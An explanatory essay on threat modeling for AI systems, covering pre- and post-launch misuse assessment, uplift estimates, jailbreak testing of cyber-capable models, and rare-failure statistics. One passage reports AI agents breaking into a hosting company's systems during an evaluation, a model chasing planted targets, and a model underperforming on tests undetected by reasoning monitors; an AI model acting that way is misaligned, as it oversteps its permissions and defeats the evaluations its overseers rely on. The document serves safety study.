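# Threat Modeling Before and After Launch for Deployed AI Systems

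## What a threat model is and when it is made

Threat modeling is a structured way of working out who could use a system to cause harm, how they could do it, how severe the harm would be, and what could prevent it. The result, usually a diagram with a list attached, is a threat model. Software engineers have made threat models since the 1990s, mostly to deal with people breaking into programs and networks. AI developers have adopted the practice and also worry that someone with ordinary access will use the system to write a fraudulent letter or plan an attack.

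A developer makes the first threat model of an AI system before release, using tests and expert opinion. After release, the developer can keep revising the threat model based on how people use the system. Some harms are found before release and others only afterward, and once a harm has happened, it can be hard to tell whether anyone could have found it sooner.

### The four questions

Most modern threat modeling comes down to four questions: what are we building, what could go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do it well? Tarandach (2025), in *Continuous Threat Modeling*, teaches them to software developers in nearly these words. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains that he worked on the wording between 2006 and 2014 and prefers "What are we working on?" for the first question, because "building" draws a team into re-examining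 everything it has already finished, where changes are hardest to make. That is good advice for a team adding a feature, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model can hardly avoid examining the whole model, since the whole model is what outsiders will use.

Inkwell is an imaginary writing assistant, used here as an example. It drafts, shortens and translates text, and can imitate a person's style from pasted samples. Much of what could go wrong with it involves misuse, the deliberate use of a system to cause harm or break its rules. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, divides each possible misuse into a "threat profile" with four parts: the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how harm would follow. One profile for Inkwell might describe a small-time fraudster with poor English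 who drafts letters in a bank's name, sends them out and collects the payments. A single ability can need several profiles. NIST's example is automated searching for security flaws, which a criminal organisation and a state would use differently.

A threat model should also cover harm that nobody intended. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises planning for users who treat an AI system's output as expert judgement, or who use the system in settings its designers never had in mind.

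The team then decides what to do about the risk. It can add a safeguard, which is anything that makes misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, running a classifier (a model that labels requests, answers or accounts as allowed or suspect), checking accounts, or restricting access. Shostack's list also includes eliminating the risk, transferring it to somebody else, and accepting it.

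According to Shostack, the fourth question began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that somebody had found some threats. He now also applies it over a longer period, looking at whether penetration tests, outside bug hunters and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems than before. Some of this evidence exists only after a product is released, so a team cannot finish answering the question before launch.

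### From design reviews to continuous work

Microsoft wrote down its first threat modeling method in 1999. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) listed six kinds of threat for the company's product teams to look for, known by the acronym STRIDE: spoofing (posing as another user), tampering with data, repudiation (doing something and being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (an ordinary user gaining an administrator's powers). Kohnfelder and Garg wanted teams to apply the list during the design phase. Their article ran in an internal journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not public for more than a decade.

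Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps attached to each stage of writing software, compulsory in 2004 (Rice, *Governing security at scale with Security Development Lifecycle*). *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the sequence. At the design stage, the team responsible for each component listed the assets the software had to protect, the interfaces through which someone could reach them, the threats to each asset and the likelihood of harm. The team then chose countermeasures. Reviewers and testers used the results to decide where to look hardest. Two to six months before the software was complete, a central security team held a Final Security Review to decide whether it was ready for customers. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that finding every remaining flaw at that point would be infeasible. They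 also wanted teams to store threat models in a form that they could update, so the process was not entirely one-off.

The method became simpler with use. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a four-step routine for engineers with modest security knowledge: draw how data flows through the product, check each element of the drawing against the STRIDE threats that usually affect that kind of element, decide on mitigations, and validate the result. The four questions grew out of this routine.

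Faster releases unsettled this arrangement. Microsoft (2024) says it moved to a "continuous" version of the lifecycle because products no longer ship once or twice a year; its services ship daily, sometimes several times a day. Reviews can therefore no longer be timed to a big release. Tarandach had introduced continuous threat modeling at Autodesk, a maker of design software, in 2018, with the motto "Threat model every story", a story being one small piece of planned work. The whole team first builds a baseline model. Each developer then checks each story for security consequences, and either fixes and records a problem or passes it to a curator who maintains the model. Shostack and Tarandach both belong to the group of practitioners behind the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which lists "continuous refinement over a single delivery" among its values.

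In this tradition, "continuous" threat modeling mostly means keeping up with the developer's own changes. Microsoft's general guidance calls for updating the threat model as the software changes. Ravindra's *Detecting Security Posture Drift in AI-Driven Software Development via Continuous Threat Modeling* takes this further by deriving threat models automatically from code and configuration, so that a team can compare versions. But an AI system can become more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing, because users discover what it can do and attackers learn what it blocks. For AI systems, continuous threat modeling therefore has to mean revising the threat model throughout the system's life, based on evidence from actual use. Newer guidance leans this way. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends logging what the system does to detect misuse and refine mitigations over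 time.

### Evaluation, red teaming and monitoring

Threat modeling is worth distinguishing from the measurements that inform it, though people often use the term loosely for all the safety work around a release.

Suppose an evaluation finds that Inkwell writes a convincing fake bank letter in nine attempts out of ten. That result measures the model's ability, but it is hard to interpret without knowing who would want such letters, whether they could already write them without help, and what else the fraud requires. A developer answers these questions in the threat model. In a master's project, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticizes assessments of AI misuse for routinely leaving the attacker unspecified, and argues that a developer should describe the attacker before running the evaluation.

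Red teaming is testing by people or programs that try to make the system fail or cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes it as more adversarial than capability evaluation because red teamers behave like a particular attacker. Red teaming, too, requires a threat model first. NIST advises comparing a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant threat actor, and a developer can't do this without first identifying that actor. The developer uses these tests and expert opinion to make its pre-launch assessment, a judgement of misuse risk at one moment before release.

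Monitoring means collecting and examining evidence from use after launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into six categories, covering whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. Attacks and misuse fall under security, so a company can monitor a great deal and learn little about misuse. Rao and colleagues argue for monitoring because developers mostly run their earlier tests in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real interactions, and because the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions.

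Monitoring only supplies evidence. A developer could log every request to Inkwell for a year without changing its threat model. Post-deployment assessment, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it, connects monitoring to the threat model by comparing what happened in the world with what the earlier risk analysis predicted.

### Three routes to the user

How much evidence there is to collect depends on how the model reaches people.

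A developer can see the most when it runs the app itself. If Inkwell's maker runs the website, it can see the requests and answers, the account behind them and that account's history, within the privacy limits it has set. It can also retrain the model, tighten a filter, redesign a button or close an account, and a change to the service reaches every user.

An application programming interface, or API, lets other companies send requests to the model from inside their own products. Say a dating site builds Inkwell into its message box. Inkwell's maker still handles the text, and it can still update the model and its filters or cut off the site's access. But it may not know which member wrote a request, and it does not see who received the message or what happened as a result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists three sorts of information used in monitoring: data on the model's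 integration and use, data from the application, and data on impacts and incidents. Here, Inkwell's maker has the first and the site has the second, but both may lack the third unless a victim complains. NIST therefore recommends that developers ask their distribution channels to monitor for misuse and share information about it.

The remaining route is to publish the model's weights, its learned parameters, for anyone to download and run. Zhang stresses that the developer can then no longer watch how people use the model or withdraw it. The developer can still read incident reports and ask hosting platforms to deal with copies altered for misuse. NIST suggests offering a model through an API first, to learn its effects before releasing the weights.

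### Why a harm comes to light only after launch

Inkwell has now launched, and users make three million edits a day with it. Four problems occur, all invented for this example, and the company first learns of them when the complaints arrive.

Once in two million edits, Inkwell drops a "not" while shortening medical instructions, so patients read "take with alcohol". The company lacked the volume to see this before launch, when a test of 10,000 edits would have had about a one-in-200 chance of catching it. In ordinary use, it happens about ten times a week.

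Meanwhile, a publicist wants the council to reject a rival firm's housing plan. Over two weeks, she uses forty Inkwell accounts to draft 3,000 letters to the planning office, each in the voice of a different worried resident. Each letter on its own is an intended use of the product. The harm is visible only when the letters are considered together, and before launch there were no letters to examine.

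Inkwell's filter blocks letters in the name of a bank, and it works at launch. Some months later, fraudsters adapt by asking for a stern letter from a gardening club about an overdue subscription and putting in the bank's name themselves. A clever red team might have guessed this move, but not every move that thousands of motivated people would try. NIST recommends a margin of safety partly because attackers keep learning after release.

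In the last case, somebody pointed out at a design meeting that a user could paste in an ex-partner's emails and get Inkwell to forge new ones in the same style. The team recorded the risk as unlikely and spent its testing time on bank letters. Two weeks after launch, a forged email appeared in a custody dispute.

The forgery, like the other three, was discovered after launch, but the company already had everything it needed to find it earlier. It did not have to wait for millions of edits, a pattern across accounts, or an opponent who had already encountered the filter. One tester with a handful of old emails could have settled the matter in an afternoon. The company made a poor decision about how to use pre-launch assessment, and blaming the method leads to the wrong fix. More monitoring would have caught the forgeries only a little sooner, while better ranking or an afternoon of testing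 could have caught the problem before anyone got hurt.

Teams make a fairly predictable mistake when they rank risks: they estimate the chance of harm per interaction and forget how many interactions there will be. Risk managers have traditionally multiplied impact by likelihood, and Microsoft's advice on AI risk warns that at massive scale this often creates false comfort about severe harms. The multiplication seems sound if "likelihood" means the chance that the harm happens to anyone over a period such as a year. The harm was probably unlikely for the typical Inkwell user, but "unlikely" was a bad forecast for all users together.

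Almost anything looks foreseeable in hindsight, which is a fair objection to this whole category. A written threat model helps address it. NIST asks developers to record their threat profiles, how they chose them and, where they can, how past predictions compared with the actual impact of similar models already in use. If the harm was listed as "unlikely", or had already happened with a comparable product, the developer had enough information to investigate it. If neither is true, whether the harm was foreseeable has to be argued case by case. The record may also show that the team tested the risk properly and accepted it for stated reasons. In that case, the harm was a consequence of that decision, and launch revealed only who would be harmed.

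## How misuse is assessed before launch

Before a launch, a developer picks the harms and actors that worry it most, measures what the model can do towards those harms, and estimates how much the model would help those actors. It then tests its safeguards by attacking them, judges how much risk remains, and decides whether to release the model, in what form and to whom. The order is loose, because a surprising test result can lead the team to revise its list of actors, and a weak safeguard can lead it to reconsider who gets access.

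Cyberattacks are a convenient example of the process because a tester can usually check whether a break-in worked, which is much easier than checking whether a fake bank letter would have fooled its reader.

### Scenarios, actors and uplift

"Hacking" is too broad a harm to test, because different attackers need different things from a model. A teenager who wants to change his grades needs help with nearly every step, so a developer worried about him should test whether the model can carry out a whole simple attack by itself. An intelligence service that wants to stay hidden in a power company's network already employs experts, and may only want the model to find software flaws that nobody else knows about. A developer worried about the intelligence service would do better to test the model on the hardest single step.

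Tests like these measure capability, meaning what the model can do under the conditions of the test. The developer also needs an estimate of uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with the AI system than without it. For one actor attempting one task, a simple version is:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intelligence service succeeds in 80% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of network without the model and 85% with it, while the teenager goes from 0% to 40%. The uplift is 5 percentage points for the service and 40 for the teenager, but the model could still add more damage through intelligence services. If they make ten such attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage, the model adds 10 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $50 million a year. If a thousand teenagers make one attempt each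 a year and each success does $100,000 of damage, the model adds 1,000 × 0.40 × $100,000, or $40 million a year. The two totals are close, and which is larger depends on estimates of attempts and damage, which testing the model can't provide.

The direct way to measure uplift is to give two similar groups of people the same task and let only one group use the model. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and they test volunteers rather than criminals. Inferring uplift from capability tests and expert opinion instead is cheaper but leaves more room for error.

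The "without" half of the formula also causes problems. An actor without the new model still has search engines, ordinary hacking tools and older AI models, including open-weight models that anyone can download. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. It has since measured a smaller gap, but warns that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps. If each developer includes everything already available in its baseline, each may find that its own model adds little, even if all their models together have made attacks far easier. Reporting uplift against two baselines, an actor with no AI and an actor with the best downloadable model, would at least make the choice of baseline visible.

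Uplift is simpler to estimate when a model works without human help. A complete novice succeeds about 0% of the time without the model, so the novice's uplift is roughly the model's own success rate.

### OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra. The level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities. After more testing, OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, explains the reasoning.

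A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one whose owners have worked to close the usual ways in. The second condition is that the model, given only a broad goal, can devise and carry out a complete attack on hardened targets using a novel strategy. Both conditions describe a model working alone, so they are at least as relevant to misuse by a teenager as to misuse by an intelligence service.

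OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Because the benchmark's answers might have been in Astra's training data, a problem called contamination, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far less text. It also found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers did not know about. These are probably the most convincing result, because Astra could hardly have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

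In expert-led assessments, Astra also compromised a hardened browser. When the browser opened a single HTML file, the model's exploit escaped the sandbox (which separates a web page from the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine. On a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

An outside evaluator found a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware:

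| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. On CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's test suites, average success rose from 27% to 59%.

None of these numbers is a threshold, so somebody still has to decide whether one browser and one operating system represent "many" critical systems, and how much it matters that Astra solved no Elite challenge. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on the evidence taken together, without tying it to one of the two conditions. It was right to err on the side of caution, because wrongly clearing a model could put a very capable hacking tool behind safeguards meant for a weaker one, which is worse than the delay and customer annoyance caused by wrongly calling it Critical.

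The rating then determined what the safeguards had to withstand. To defend against misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to check the traffic, and looks for abuse afterwards and disrupts it. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a version of the model that refuses a broader range of cyber requests.

Red teamers attacked the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusal training. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This gap may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on September 3, explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so lower scores for those models are expected. As a useful precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts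 in these tests from an attacker it had not used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to resist one particular attacker.

A 91.5% refusal rate offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failing, ten in a row would all fail about 41% of the time (0.915 to the tenth power), so the attacker would get through at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the test prompts were deliberately hard, so 59% is not a forecast. Still, the calculation shows why OpenAI also ran a tougher test, in which automated attackers could read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. When attackers had *n* attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too.

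OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the system card on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the deployed service. An attacker who jailbreaks the model still has to get past those classifiers and avoid losing the account. But testing the model alone does not measure how often all of these defenses fail together. They may well do so if a request disguised to get past the model also gets past the classifiers.

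Besides misuse, OpenAI's threat model treated the model itself as a possible source of harm, even with no malicious user. OpenAI's agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then placed tempting targets around the hardest tasks in that evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, pursued them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

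OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's remaining weaknesses. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to underperform on an evaluation, it could do so without being caught. This doesn't cast doubt on the cyber finding, because that finding rests on high scores and a model can't fake an exploit that works.

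OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is the hardest step for an outsider to check. Another laboratory can repeat a capability test, and Irregular's results broadly agree with OpenAI's, but there is no comparable way to measure whether the risk has been minimized "sufficiently", and OpenAI also wanted to sell the model. Outsiders can see how the judgement affected Astra's development and release. OpenAI delayed parts of both for several weeks. It then released the model broadly but planned to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and then extend them to users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. It also accepted that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, and expected more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run.

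OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, uses the same structure for the next model. It has separate parts for capabilities, safeguards and threat modeling, and again includes evaluations for the Critical cyber level.

### A simulated company network

Two weeks later, AISI published the results of its own test of both Astra models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new cyber range, a simulated network on which people or programs can practise attacks. The range, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with its own threat model and did not deliberately leave a way in.

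*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a set-up that resembles a careful company's office network. It has separate administrative domains for corporate work, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for any of its domains. AISI told them to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research domain, which would give them control of that domain's Windows machines. It gave them no instructions for doing so.

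GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate below about 78% on this range would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time, though 12 successes don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds.

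AISI measured the models' capability with their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use with safeguards on. They come closer to what an attacker could do after stealing the model or finding a jailbreak that defeats every layer of safeguards.

Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, was there to notice a strange connection and cut it off during the attack. The models therefore did not face the risk that an intruder would take by experimenting for 15 hours on a well-run company's network. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches.

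The models also started with more access than AISI intended. A router configuration error let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the computers at the network's edge, as a real attacker would have had to do. The error can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, but nobody can tell from these runs how the Astra models would have done without it.

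Zorz notes AISI's view that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test leaves the uplift for an expert team unknown. For a novice, it supports an upper estimate of close to 100 percentage points on this network under these conditions, which a threat modeler would have to lower to account for safeguards and defenders. At $168 a run, the price of computing will not keep many people from trying, so preventing attacks depends almost entirely on those safeguards and defenders.

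### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its pre-launch assessment had found large capability gains, according to the model's system card. Instead, a limited set of partners would use the model in a defensive cybersecurity programme.

*Overview*, an outside summary of the system card, reports that the model succeeded in 84% of attempts on a test built around flaws in the Firefox 147 browser, compared with 15.2% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The model also solved every task in Cybench, another set of security challenges. A perfect score can't show how much further the model's ability goes, which is a reason to find a harder test.

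AISI tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

An attacker can retry after a failure, so a success rate of three out of ten can still be dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Repeated attempts are riskier on a real network because a failure can alert its owners, and AISI notes that its ranges at the time imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, when a single success is enough to cause serious damage, the probability of at least one success is a better measure of risk than the average success rate.

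TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model to about 150 organisations under the name Project Glasswing. This was meant to let defenders find flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic changed who could use the model without changing its abilities.

According to *Overview*, Anthropic restricted the model because of its cyber capabilities, not because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written safety framework, required it. A threshold written in advance triggered OpenAI's stronger safeguards for Astra, whereas people at Anthropic seem to have judged from the results that an ordinary release would be a mistake. Their judgment is reassuring, but the written rules are less so, because a company under more commercial pressure could have released the model under the same rules.

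The restriction also allowed time for better safeguards. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two forms, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which passes requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic had set the safeguards cautiously and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It has since allowed some searching for software vulnerabilities in Fable 5.1, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can now apply for the less restricted form, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

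It is very hard to know whether holding Mythos Preview back prevented any attacks, because attacks that never happened leave no records and no one can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. The harm to defenders outside the 150 or so organisations with access, who had to manage without the model, is also hard to measure. Any judgment of the decision has to rest mostly on what Anthropic knew at the time, and on that basis it looks sound.

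### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3

An older assessment is easier to compare with what happened afterward. In June 2020, OpenAI opened its API to developers and researchers, giving them access to GPT-3, a model that could write fluent text on almost any subject. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviewed the experience nearly two years later.

OpenAI had been studying malicious uses of AI since 2018, with particular attention to influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion by deception. Its early rules and detection systems therefore focused on risks such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that wrote computer code. Once GPT-3 had users, OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse it for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products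 and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

OpenAI divides the misuse that surprised it into kinds it "didn't anticipate" and kinds it anticipated but expected to see less of. The distinction is useful, but OpenAI doesn't say which examples belong in which group.

OpenAI seems to have foreseen the medical spam but ranked the risk too low. Elsewhere in the retrospective, it says it intended its rate limits, which cap how much a customer can generate in a given time, to curb spam or misleading content. It does not date those limits, so they may have come after the first spammers. But people had been advertising dubious pills by email for decades before GPT-3, and a model that writes endless variations of an advertisement is plainly useful to them. A team asking who would pay for cheap persuasive text should have put spammers near the top of its list.

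Racist role-play is harder to classify. OpenAI could easily have tested before launch whether GPT-3 would produce racist text. It admits that it filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research artifact, not a product. The demand for racist role-play was less obvious, because threat models usually start with an attacker and a victim, and someone acting out a racist fantasy with a chatbot may not be trying to deceive or injure anyone else. OpenAI could have foreseen the content, and probably that some users would want it, but it would have struggled to estimate how many.

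So neither example is good evidence of misuse that only a launch could have revealed. Before launch, OpenAI lacked a decent estimate of how common each kind would be. The poor ranking had consequences, as OpenAI says it took longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy.

A safeguard built around the wrong misuse scenario can have little effect, as OpenAI found when it limited the length of GPT-3's output. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading texts by hand, and OpenAI set the limit because it reasoned that an AI model would make such texts cheaper to produce. It later ran a pilot study with longer outputs and found that the restrictions had little effect on policy violations. The company came to think that short pieces could be the greater risk, if people used them to spread misleading content or make it look popular.

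The logic was reasonable, but it assumed that attackers worked as they did when writing took much more work. A propagandist with a text generator no longer has to choose between one long article and a few comments. He can generate thousands of comments, each well under the limit. Someone who wants an article can ask for it in pieces and join them together, as a tester could have discovered in minutes. OpenAI could therefore have avoided part of this mistake by analysis alone. Finding the rest required measuring the limit's effect on real violations, which took real customers, but a small pilot before opening the service widely would have been enough.

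The retrospective supports the criticism that OpenAI prepared too little for common, mundane abuse, but it does not prove that the company was wrong to fear influence operations. The figure of "hundreds of actors" includes only those OpenAI caught, and a seller of miracle cures who generates the same advertisement all day is easier to catch than a propagandist who writes plausible comments from several accounts. OpenAI also reviewed customers' intended uses, and its early defences may have deterred the groups they were designed to stop.

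Developers can now draw on years of evidence from real users when they assess a new model before launch. In 2022, OpenAI said that academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Its 2026 tests include "Production Benchmarks", which it builds to resemble difficult conversations from real use of its models. This evidence helps most with kinds of abuse that have already happened, but a model with a new ability can still attract users unlike any that developers have seen.

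### Severe harms and releases that cannot be undone

The hard part of assessing GPT-3 was estimating how many people would want to do each harmful thing, which testing the model could not show. For Astra, OpenAI instead needed to know whether the model could break into a well-defended system at all. One working exploit is strong evidence that it can, regardless of who the future users are.

Pre-launch assessment is most valuable for severe harms that a single successful misuse can cause. A developer can discover a spam problem after launch, close the accounts and improve the filter. The first victims still lose money, but the harm is tolerable. If the harm is an attack that shuts down a hospital network, waiting for evidence from use means waiting for the attack. A false alarm before launch does much less harm, even if it delays a good product by several weeks.

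A test can establish that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are decent evidence that it would struggle on its own on a similar network, but they do not rule out success with an expert guiding it. Developers should therefore leave a margin between the ability they measured and the ability they are prepared to release.

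The case for testing before launch is even stronger when the developer can't withdraw the model. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights, it could not have blocked the spammers who later used the model, because they would not have needed accounts.

Publishing the weights also changes which test results matter. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and train away many of its refusals. A test with safeguards off, like AISI's, therefore shows roughly what users can get from an open-weight model, whereas for a model behind an API it shows what happens if every protection fails.

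## Rare failures that appear only with heavy use

Inkwell dropped a "not" once in two million edits, and the company's 10,000 tests had almost no chance of catching it. Rare failures like this are so unlikely in any single use that tests miss them, but they appear with heavy use. No developer can run as many tests as its users will. Since early 2025, however, researchers have published several ways to estimate before launch, from far smaller samples, how often such failures will occur. OpenAI has checked one of these methods against what happened after release. The methods work well on some rare failures and hardly at all on others.

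### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that each use of a system fails with probability *p*, that the uses are independent of one another, and that people use the system *N* times. The expected number of failures is *Np*, and the chance of seeing any failure at all is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When *p* is small, the chance of at least one failure is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends only on the product *Np*. For Inkwell, *p* is one in two million and *N* is three million edits a day, so *Np* is 1.5. The company should expect about three failures every two days, and at least one failure on 78% of days.

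The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. If *Np* is 1, that chance is only 63%, because some days bring two or three failures and others bring none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) treats the two as equal in a footnote about a model that answers a million queries a day, though the error doesn't affect the paper's results. A developer worried about a single catastrophe needs the chance of at least one failure, while a developer deciding how many staff to hire to handle complaints needs the expected number.

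If *Np* is 3, the chance of at least one failure rises to 95%. Testers can use the same calculation to find the highest plausible failure rate after *n* tests without a failure. They solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for *p*, which gives about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer that runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 0.1%. At 100 million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% means 100,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of use.

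Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty runs of 3,000 tests would show no failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and the test can't distinguish between these cases.

The rule also depends on assumptions that safety tests often break. The tests have to be independent, and 3,000 prompts made by rewording 30 questions may provide little more evidence than 30 tests. They also have to come from the same mix of requests that users will send. Developers usually pick hard cases instead, which is why OpenAI warns that error rates on its Production Benchmarks do not represent average traffic. A clean result on hard cases is stronger evidence than the rule suggests about the failures those cases target, but almost no evidence about other failures. Finally, somebody has to notice the failure, and a tired reader could easily overlook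 one missing "not" in 3,000 shortened leaflets.

### One question, ten thousand answers

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. A failure can therefore be rare because few requests cause it, or because common requests cause it only occasionally. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) separates these cases by holding the input fixed and searching only for rare outputs. Inkwell's one failure in two million could come from an oddly formatted leaflet that fails half the time, or from a tiny chance of failure on every leaflet. The company could fix the first problem with a patch, but would probably have to retrain the model to fix the second.

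Most safety tests collect only one or a few answers per question. Angell and colleagues asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions without using a jailbreak. They first generated a single answer to each question by picking the most probable next word at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each question. They used another model to classify which answers were harmful.

| Model | Questions with a harmful single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
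|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Based on the single answers, a developer could have called four of these models safe. Single answers also hide differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on one answer, but their results differ when more answers are counted.

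The figures in the right-hand column may be too high, because the judge could also make a mistake on any of the 10,000 answers to each question. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on its own, give 63% of questions at least one "harmful" answer. The real judge's error rate was probably lower, given Olmo's 17.9%, but some of the hits may still be false alarms. The models tested are also far smaller than the ones most people use. Even so, these results give good reason not to treat one refusal as proof that a model will keep refusing.

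### Forecasting from the ten worst questions

When a model refuses all of a thousand test questions, a developer can still learn from how close each one came to producing a failure, because some come much closer than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to forecast what will happen with many more questions.

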